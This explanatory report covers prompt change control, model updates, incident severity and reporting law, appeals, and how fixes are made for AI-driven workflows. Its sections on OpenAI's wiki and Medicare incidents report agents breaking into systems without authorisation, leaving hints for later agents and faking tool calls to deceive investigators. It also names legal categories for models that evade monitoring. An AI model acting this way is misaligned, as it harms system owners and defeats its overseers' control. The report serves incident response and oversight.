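xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. It had been in a similar position in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed that change on a former OpenAI employee. If both explanations are right, the company had three months' warning that one person could alter the live prompt.

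In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the bot's code. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. A few days earlier, the company had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Publishing the prompt let outsiders read that line but didn't test its effect. Controls against unauthorised edits also do little to stop a bad change that the company approves.

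The insurer can enforce its own rule with software instead of relying on staff to follow it. The workflow should load a prompt only if its fingerprint matches that of an approved version, and alert someone if the fingerprints don't match. No single employee should be able to both write a version and approve it.

### When the provider changes the model

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how model updates affect unchanged prompts. They measured how well several versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice. Performance declined in 22.9% of the comparisons between an older and a newer version. Declines of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out, because the model had met those only by default. For instance, answers from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were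 14% less likely to mention customer support than answers from the May version.

Tests should cover requirements that nobody wrote into the prompt. If the model has always mentioned the right to appeal in its letters without being told to, the insurer should test for that before it switches version. Writing every requirement into the prompt isn't a good solution, since Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as they added more. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may follow long prompts better, but a provider can still change what its model does by default.

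The insurer should treat each move to a newer model version as a change with its own request, tests and trial. It should start the process well before the provider retires the old version, because it can't roll back after that.

When the model changes, the insurer has to reset the threshold too. Suppose the old version was wrong on 3% of the claims it scored at 97% confidence, so the workflow decided them automatically. The new version is more confident, and it is wrong on 8% of the claims it gives the same score. If the insurer still converts scores to error rates in the old way, those claims never reach a handler. Errors on them cost an average of $16 per claim, while a review costs $12, so deciding 700 of them automatically each month would lose the insurer $2,800. The insurer should score its labelled past claims again with the new version, then release the model, the prompt and the threshold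 as one numbered set, so that a rollback restores all three. Engineers should still test each change separately to know which one caused any difference.

Changing only the threshold is easier to test, at least when the insurer raises it. If the insurer raises it from 6% to 8%, handlers have already decided the past claims in between, so the insurer can count how many the model got wrong. If the insurer lowers it to 4%, the workflow decided the past claims in between by itself, so the insurer has right answers only for those in its random audits.

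### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a plan for future changes along with a medical device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA normally assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this suits AI poorly, because its makers expect to change it. The FDA has been developing these plans, called predetermined change control plans, since 2019. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have.

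*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update of this kind to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the targets the FDA had accepted for the original, both for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers had to test it on patients whose data they hadn't used in retraining and show that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

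*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that such a plan doesn't permit new uses or the unrestricted replacement of a model. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* adds that manufacturers should track versions and publish a summary of the planned changes and tests. Similarly, the EU's AI Act normally requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, unless the provider specified the change in the first assessment. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't set out how detailed that specification must be.

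Few manufacturers use the American predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan (5.4%), and that 72% of the plans included all four elements the researchers looked for. The researchers couldn't identify why so few manufacturers used the plans. The figures don't show whether devices with a plan are safer or improve faster.

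The insurer doesn't need a regulator's permission to edit a prompt, but it could still borrow the idea by having its managers agree once on which changes are routine.

| Change | Approval | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt | A second reader | The 50 most important cases |
| A new prompt line, or a threshold kept between 4% and 8% | A second reader and the workflow's owner | All past cases, then a week on 5% of claims |
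| A newer version of the same model | The same two people and the incident lead | All past cases, a recalculated threshold, then a release in stages |
| A new use, such as pricing policies | Outside the plan, so managers decide afresh | A new test set |

A spelling correction needs a test because even a change of spacing can affect the output.

### Speed or control?

Reviewing a change before release delays the savings if the change is an improvement. If version 32 would cut the error rate from 4% to 3%, it would prevent about 3.3 errors a day, saving $667 at $200 each. A two-week review would forgo about $9,300. But if the change raised the error rate to 6% and nobody noticed for two months, it would cost about $80,000. On these figures, the review is worth the delay if more than about one change in ten would turn out that badly and the tests would catch it. It's less clearly worthwhile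 for a team whose changes almost always work, or whose tests miss most faults.

A slow process also creates risks. Staff save up edits and release ten together, which makes a fault harder to trace, or they bypass the review. The insurer can avoid much of the delay by preparing the tests in advance. A computer can run 780 claims overnight, and a second reader can study a prompt in half an hour. Most of the remaining wait is for the live trial, which managers can shorten when a change affects only a few claims and is easy to undo.

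## Who must be told about an incident, and how fast?

The insurer could pause its workflow, reopen the wrong declines and release a better prompt without telling anyone outside the company. The laws on AI and personal data probably wouldn't stop it. But a customer who received a wrong letter can't tell that the fault was the insurer's, and she may act on the letter before a correction arrives. Before the insurer can warn her, someone inside the company with authority to act has to learn of the fault.

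### Severity levels

An incident's severity level determines whom to call and how soon. A handler who notices a fault at 7 p.m. then doesn't have to judge whether it justifies disturbing a manager. The insurer could use three levels, based on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

| Level | Any one of these is enough | Whom to call | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
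| 1 | Serious or permanent harm to anyone; repairable harm to more than 1,000 people | The incident lead, chief executive, lawyer and privacy officer | At once, day or night |
| 2 | Repairable harm to between 20 and 1,000 people | The incident lead, claims manager and compliance officer | Within an hour |
| 3 | Repairable harm to fewer than 20 people; a near miss | The claims manager and the engineer on duty | By the end of the next working day |

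Suppose handlers catch three misread dates during the trial of a new prompt, before the letters go out. This near miss is Level 3, but someone should still look for letters with errors the handlers missed. If tests with planted errors show that handlers catch 60% of mistakes, catching three suggests that about two other wrong letters went out.

The 200 wrong declines are Level 2, because the insurer can reopen the claims and pay them. But on Wednesday morning the appeals desk may know of only three, which would be Level 3. The grade should therefore depend on an estimate of how many people are affected, not on the number of complaints. A fault that affects a fifth of claims has reached about 130 people after two days. If one of them is stranded abroad without money for medicine, that alone makes the incident Level 1.

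An incident is also Level 1 if the letter tool attaches one customer's doctor's note to another customer's letter. Only one person's privacy suffers and she loses no money, but nobody can undo the disclosure of her diagnosis to a stranger.

Early grades are partly guesses, so the insurer should start with the worst plausible level and lower it as evidence comes in. If the first grade is too low, the people who most need to know will hear last.

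### What the law requires

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since passed their own reporting laws for developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the duties below fall on the companies that build AI.

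| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55, with a voluntary code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | The AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
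| EU: GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Any organisation responsible for the data | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the people |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
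| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state | 72 hours |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which defines a critical safety incident in the same way as California and New York.

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it causes one of four kinds of harm, even indirectly. Somebody dies or suffers serious damage to their health, critical infrastructure is disrupted seriously and irreversibly, property or the environment suffers serious harm, or someone breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

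The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The deadlines in the table are outer limits, and they can run from the day the deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to the amended text from Osborne Clarke. If a bank notices a serious incident in its credit-scoring system on 1 March and tells the provider on 12 March, the provider may have only four days left. A deployer must therefore contact the provider immediately, and its contract with the provider should name someone who will answer.

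An incomplete first report is acceptable if a full one follows. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it can't change the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is in tension with the usual advice to roll back first. The rule restricts investigations, so it probably doesn't prevent a provider from stopping harm, but copying the faulty version and phoning the authority before a rollback would avoid most of the difficulty.

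In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that an indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough to require a report. For example, a provider would have to report a wrong medical analysis that caused harm only after a doctor relied on it, and possibly a loan refusal based on a flawed assessment. A misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy can count as a malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

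A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that the draft covers infringements of rights only if they are significant and on a large scale. A wrong refusal caused by one misread payslip wouldn't need a report, but a credit model that systematically refused people from certain neighbourhoods might.

Under the AI Act, companies that already report incidents under equivalent EU laws generally have to report only violations of fundamental rights, as Jones Walker points out. One of those laws is DORA, which covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms.

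The Commission expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define them, so the reporting duty will have little practical effect before December 2027. After that, a company that fails to report could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Incidents with no clear deadline

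The rules for general-purpose models are in force, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The code of practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

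These categories don't easily fit an AI system that misbehaves without causing obvious damage. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for developers to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concludes that such behaviour has no obvious reporting deadline.

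News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. ABC Color quotes a Commission spokesman confirming that the company had sent an incident report. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki incident. Euractiv also found that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry its agents had used in May. Independent researchers said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

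The Article 55 duties also leave a gap because they apply once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal model that OpenAI never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable anyway, but that future incidents may not be.

The American laws are narrower still. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) sets out their four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

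Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in meets every part of the fourth category. One condition is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure skill at cyberattacks, not to provoke deception. But in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The faked tool calls that METR's investigators reported in late August strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive, but that report came 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A company with 15 days or 72 hours to report would often have to decide before anyone had collected such evidence. Arnold and Llerena make the same complaint about the laws in general, because the definitions require companies to have information before they report that the report is supposed to produce.

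The insurer's misread dates fall outside all of these laws, so it would have no duty under them to tell a regulator, even though two hundred people could lose money they were owed. Travel claims don't appear to be a high-risk use, the insurer doesn't develop frontier models, and misreading a date probably isn't a personal data breach, which requires a failure of security. The insurer's supervisor may have separate rules. The misdirected doctor's note, however, exposes health data, so the insurer would probably have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours and the customer without undue delay. Weekends count, so if the insurer finds out at 4 p.m. on a Friday, it has until 4 p.m. on Monday to notify the authority.

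### Telling the people affected

Reports to a regulator don't necessarily reach customers. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people in plain language about a high-risk data breach, its likely consequences and what the organisation is doing about them. Article 73 of the AI Act contains no similar duty to notify people harmed by a serious incident.

The insurer should tell the customers anyway, and it doesn't have to wait until it has identified all 200. It made about 1,000 decisions during the three days of the fault. Besides the 200 wrong declines, there were probably about 160 ordinary ones, since the workflow normally declines a fifth of claims. A message to all 360 could go out on the day of the pause:

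"A fault affected some decisions we made between 11 and 14 May. We are checking yours and will write again by Friday. You don't need to appeal. If you need money urgently, call this number."

The message will give 160 people some false hope, even though it doesn't promise a payment. But if the insurer waits a week to be certain, some of the other 200 may suffer losses that a late payment can't repair. The message also makes the insurer responsible for finding the mistakes.

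In the second letter, the insurer should give the new decision, explain what went wrong in a sentence such as "our software read 4 May as 5 April", and ask whether the delay cost the customer anything. It should also extend the appeal deadline by the length of the delay, because a customer waiting for the recheck had no reason to appeal.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the agency, and the warning then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament show where the delays occurred.

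OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

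OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using a public inbox for security tips. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

Staff at Services Australia saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They began to validate it on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. They graded the incident "low" impact and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. By then, the vulnerability had stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI learned of it, including five days after the email arrived.

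The agency told the minister's advisers on 17 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard two days later. When an adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute, the agency's security chief replied that the initial effort had gone into verifying and containing the break-in.

The "low" grade may have described the damage accurately. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the grade was a poor guide to who needed to be told, because this may have been the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website. The insurer could avoid this problem by adding a question to its severity form: "Does anyone outside the team need to act on this, or to answer questions about it?" The chief executive can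 then hear about an incident the same day, even if it stays at Level 3.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay, but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. He also said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the incident, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

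Kwon's second reason, given in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, was that staff had thought of the break-in as a technical matter and so wrote to technical contacts. OpenAI now monitors training models in real time during tests, and in October it warned the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours.

Some early warnings will be wrong, and too many can overwhelm the people who receive them. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and a message about every suspicious line would have overwhelmed the recipients. A useful first warning should therefore give the time of the event, the system involved, how sure the sender is, something the recipient can check, and whether the weakness might still be open. Services Australia could have used a warning with just these details on 12 August.

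The insurer can prepare both to send and to receive such warnings. To send them, it needs a list of out-of-hours contacts at its provider, regulators and bank. It also needs to know what happens to a warning that arrives in its own security inbox at 2.42 a.m., which it can find out by sending a test.

In September OpenAI set deadlines for making incidents public of six business days if the facts are ready and 12 if they need a minor investigation. If the longer deadline had applied from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before the email. But the company chose these deadlines itself, and neither seems to cover a case that needs a major investigation.

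### How complete are public records of incidents?

An organisation can also report an incident voluntarily. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and publishes summaries, mostly based on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. It has also proposed a common reporting framework, a standard set of questions about what happened, who suffered harm and which system was involved. If countries used the same questions, researchers could compare their reports. The European Commission wants its own approach to match these projects, according to its notice about the draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025).

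These collections are useful for learning how AI systems fail, but they can't show how often. A famous company's embarrassing chatbot is much more likely to make the news than 200 wrong letters from a travel insurer. The number of entries can also rise simply because journalists become more interested.

Even large AI companies' incidents reach the public unevenly. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed both the wiki incident and the RubyGems activity. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in mid-September. By the October hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations, and the public may never learn what happened at many of them.

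### Does compulsory reporting discourage candour?

A company that looks hard for failures finds more of them, and if it has to report each one, it may face more regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and bad press than a competitor that never looked. Under the AI Act, authorities must act within seven days of a report, and they can recall a product. Employees who know this may avoid writing down a suspicion, or tell a lawyer about it before they tell an engineer.

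Badly designed duties can make this worse. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a law that requires a company to report only when its risk assessment finds something, but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Such a law gives companies a reason to assess less. But they also point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A duty that applies to everyone at least removes that disadvantage. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it would support compulsory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". OpenAI had good reason to sound cooperative in its position, but its complaint about having to invent its own standard is believable.

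American aviation deals with this problem by separating accidents from near misses. Airlines and pilots must report accidents to the government. For lesser events, such as flying at the wrong altitude, a pilot can send a confidential report to NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots. NASA removes the names and shares what it learns. If the pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. NASA has collected these reports since 1976, and many describe mistakes that nobody else would have noticed.

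The same division could work for AI, with compulsory reports of serious harm and protected reports of near misses. Arnold and Llerena suggest measures that would fit this, including a brief initial notice, a fuller report once the company has contained the incident, and permission to combine and anonymise reports. But anonymity would be hard to provide. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a report that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment would practically identify its author. NASA's system also protects individuals, who can lose their licences, whereas an AI company might use similar protection to avoid paying people it had harmed. The protection should therefore cover penalties for reporting but not claims for compensation.

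An insurer can set up an internal reporting system without waiting for a law. A handler who catches a misread date could send a two-line report to someone other than the claims manager, and the insurer could promise that nobody will use it against her or the colleague who edited the prompt. Managers should not set a target for fewer reports. If handlers send 20 one month and none the next, the workflow may have improved, but it's at least as likely that they have stopped reporting problems.

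## How do lessons reach prompts and policy, and do they last?

A handler who reports a misread date, or a customer who wins an appeal over one, has found an error in a single claim. Other customers benefit only if somebody connects that error with similar claims and changes the workflow. Organisations often correct only the individual case, sometimes fixing the same mistake hundreds of times.

### From one appeal to a general change

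The insurer overturns 60 declines in a month. Each week, someone on the appeals desk should group the latest ones by the reviewer's reason code, then by anything else they share, such as a policy clause, an airline or a version of the web form. Two or three similar cases are enough reason to look for a common cause, because most customers with the same problem won't have appealed.

To work out what kind of fault it is, the insurer can start by asking whether a careful handler, reading the original documents and following the written policy, would also have declined these claims. If so, the policy is at fault, and a better prompt would only apply it more faithfully. If not, the insurer should check whether the workflow had the wrong facts, such as someone else's booking, and repair the data or the form if it did. If the facts were right, the insurer should check whether the scores understate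 the chance of error, and recalculate its threshold if they do. If the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence despite having the right facts, the insurer has to change the prompt, the model or the checks around it.

An insurer's reviewers sometimes pay a claim that the policy doesn't cover, because refusing would be harsh. The insurer should record these payments separately. A single payment is an act of generosity, but 20 made for the same reason suggest that managers should change the policy, so that customers who never appealed get the same treatment.

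Each change needs an owner, a date and a way to tell that it's finished. "Improve date handling" has none of these. A better entry is "By 12 June, the head of claims software will make the letter tool compare every trip date with the booking. The change is finished when the tool stops all 200 misdated claims." The owner must have authority to make the change. If nobody involved can rewrite the policy, engineers will adjust the prompt to work around it.

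The case then goes into the regression tests along with some similar cases. For the misread dates, these could include 04/05 for a trip in April and for one in May, 13/05, which can only mean 13 May, and a trip that did start before the cover began. Without the last one, a change that paid every claim with a date in it would pass.

If the fault was in the prompt or the data, the insurer should reopen every decision it affected. A policy change is harder, because the earlier decisions followed the policy at the time. The insurer can reasonably apply a more generous policy only to new claims. But if the old policy was unlawful, or contradicted what the insurer had told customers, it owes the earlier customers a correction too.

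Finally, someone has to check whether the fault has come back. In the earlier audit, 12 of 200 declines (6%) were wrong because of dates. If a new audit of 200 declines finds no such errors, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the rate is now below 1.5%. It should repeat the audit after six months, since a later edit may undo the repair.

### The cartoon that won 210 appeals

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Sixteen months later Meta's software removed it because reviewers had mistakenly added the image to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that the software can find and remove wherever they appear.

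The case reached the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions. The Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 users appealed against removals of the image and 210 won. But each successful appeal restored only one post and left the image in the bank. Meta's software alerted its engineers to the successful appeals at about the time it removed the user's post. A month later, the image was still in the bank, and the Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people who could remove it.

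The user who appealed to the Board was apparently one of the five who lost. Meta had upheld the removal under a different policy, and later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Users whose posts are back online have little reason to appeal to the Board, so the 210 correct reviews might never have exposed the fault in the bank.

Meta could have acted after far fewer appeals. If reviewers normally reverse about 30% of contested removals, the chance that the first five appeals over an ordinary image all succeed is 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400. With thousands of images in the banks, some alerts triggered by five straight reversals would be false, but a person can recheck an image in a few minutes.

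The Board recommended that Meta reassess images with many successful appeals, limit the time it takes to remove a mistaken image from a bank, and publish error rates. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement against a group of images after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a large enough share of appeals succeed. Meta expected more teams to adopt it but said that no single team ran all the banks. For some established banks, staff could identify images with a high appeal rate within 48 hours, while audits for newer banks were still in development. Meta refused to publish error rates in the form the Board wanted, arguing that a later step may correct an earlier mistake and that the figures would give an incomplete picture.

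Meta declared the recommendation on time limits complete in its update for the second half of 2025, more than three years after the decision. When its software finds an unusually high number of matches for an image, Meta now pauses enforcement until someone reviews the image. If the review is late, enforcement against that image stops permanently. This protects users from slow reviews, but it could also leave a harmful image online.

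The new trigger is based on the number of matches, so it can work before anyone appeals, but it may miss an image that few people post and reviewers keep restoring. A new dashboard includes overturn rates, which Meta uses as one signal among many. Meta gave the Board its review guidance confidentially, and the public update has no figures on how often teams meet the time limit.

### When the policy is wrong

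Australia's robo-debt system, which didn't use an AI model, made the same mistake many times. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system took annual income from tax records and could spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no income. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system could demand money back even though she had reported her income correctly.

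In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. According to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, the department neither appealed against such rulings nor applied them to everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and they didn't bind the department in other cases. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, so it was easier to keep the scheme going by quietly accepting each loss. The government conceded in the Federal Court only in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's ruling. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

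In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, appeals often failed because the courts accepted the tax authority's harsh rule. The authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's allowance over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. A risk model that helped it choose whom to check used nationality as a factor. The highest administrative court supported the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

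There had been earlier warnings. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, and a lawyer inside the tax authority advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. A parliamentary inquiry reported on the scandal in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

An organisation that measured only overturn rates would have seen little wrong in the Dutch case, because reviewers who apply a harsh rule correctly overturn few decisions. The insurer therefore needs a way to record results that comply with the policy but are unfair. It could add a box to the appeal record labelled "correct under the policy, but seems wrong", and require the managers responsible for the policy to read those cases every month.

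*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) proposes that research on challenging AI should focus less on system features and more on how organisations handle criticism. The Dutch memo and Meta's alert support this. In both cases, someone or something inside the organisation had identified the problem, but the people with authority to act either didn't hear about it or didn't respond.

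### Strong and weak fixes

Hospitals have investigated serious mistakes for decades, and their experience suggests that a good investigation can still end in a poor remedy. They commonly use root cause analysis, in which a team traces an event to its causes and recommends changes. American hospital safety specialists rank these recommendations by how much they depend on people remembering to do something. Redesigning equipment so that a nurse can't connect the wrong tube is a strong action, a checklist is in the middle, and training or a new written warning is weak.

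In 2017 Kellogg and colleagues reported on 302 root cause analyses done over eight years at one American academic hospital. The most common proposed solution was training (20%), followed by changing a process (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). The same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses. In 2018 Hibbert and colleagues rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses in the Australian state of Victoria as strong (8%), medium (44%) or weak (48%).

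Neither study shows that weak recommendations caused later accidents, and the ranking relies more on engineering experience than on trials. A weak action such as a reminder appeals to teams because it takes almost no effort, needs nobody else's permission, and can be marked complete within days. Adding a line to a prompt appeals for the same reasons.

The insurer could rank its own options in a similar way.

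| Fix | For the misread dates | Strength | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the source of the mistake | Replace the typed date with a calendar | Strong | The fault starts with a form or an unnecessary step |
| Remove a permission | Stop the workflow from sending declines based on dates | Strong | The harm is serious or hard to undo |
| Add a check in code | Compare the date with the booking before any letter goes out | Fairly strong | Software can compare the facts exactly |
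| Change the policy | Treat an unclear date as covered unless the booking contradicts it | Depends on who applies it | Careful staff reach the same bad result |
| Add a prompt line | Tell the model that customers may write the day or the month first | Weak | The fault concerns wording, tone or judgement |
| Train or remind staff | Ask handlers to look out for dates | Weak | As support for another fix |

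A calendar on the web form prevents the ambiguity for everyone who uses it, but it won't help with dates on scanned receipts. A check against the booking covers those too, and it works the same way on every claim. Removing a permission creates work for handlers. If 200 declines a month depend on a date, reviewing them at 12 minutes each will take another 40 hours. The insurer can use a quick, weak fix while it builds a stronger one, as long as the stronger one keeps its owner and deadline after the pressure has gone.

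Code also enforces a bad policy more reliably than a prompt does. The robo-debt software calculated its averages correctly. A prompt that told a model to consider each person's circumstances might have done less damage. The insurer should settle whether the policy is right before coding it.

### Why not add a line to the prompt each time?

Suppose the insurer has two incidents a month and adds one line to the prompt after each. After two years the prompt has 48 extra lines, all of which seemed sensible at the time. Each new line changes how the model handles other work and makes it less likely to follow all the lines.

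*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models stayed fairly good at following each instruction, but the share of responses that followed every instruction fell as the number grew. Part of this is simple probability. If a model follows each rule 98% of the time and its lapses are independent, the chance that it follows all *n* rules is

0.98^*n*,

which is 82% for 10 rules and 20% for 80.

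Newer models have the same difficulty. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with between 10 and 160 rules at once. Software could check each rule, such as using a required word or writing a set number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that met them all. Changing the format of the rules, or moving them between the system prompt and the user's message, didn't prevent this. A response failed if it broke even one rule, so the models may still have followed most of them.

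*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews many measurements of how well models follow large numbers of instructions. In IFScale, a 2025 test in which models had to include specified words in a business report, even the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 instructions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones. Staff tend to add lines about incidents at the end of a prompt, so the model may be most likely to drop the newest lesson. In Kutomanov's own test, GPT-4o mini could apply about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but that model is old and the task was replacing words in meaningless text.

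An insurer's prompt may be able to hold more lines than these figures suggest, because nearly every rule in such tests applies to every response, while a line about one airline's receipts affects only a few claims. But Kutomanov cites a 2025 test that used real AI agents' instructions, including some that applied only under certain conditions. Even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

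The insurer should also be careful about using a second model to check whether the first obeyed the prompt, because the score may be far too favourable. In one set of results that Kutomanov describes, a model acting as judge scored responses to ten instructions at 65.7%, while a program that checked the same requirements scored them at 21.3%.

A limit on the prompt's length would help. If the limit is 40 lines, anyone who wants to add another has to remove one or move it into code. Each line should carry the number of the incident that led to it, because otherwise nobody will dare to delete it. For example, once the letter tool compares every date with the booking, the insurer can test the prompt without its line about dates and delete the line if the regression tests still pass.

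### An agent that writes its own rules

Researchers have also tried to automate the whole process of turning an incident into a rule meant to prevent a repeat. *AIR*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does this inside the agent's working loop. A developer writes a response rule with three parts: the tool that triggers it, a plain-language description of what counts as an incident, and the repair. After each use of that tool, the agent checks whether the description fits what just happened.

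In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's settings copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The rule makes the agent delete the copy, confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed, and end its original task. The agent then writes a second kind of rule, a guardrail, which blocks future plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

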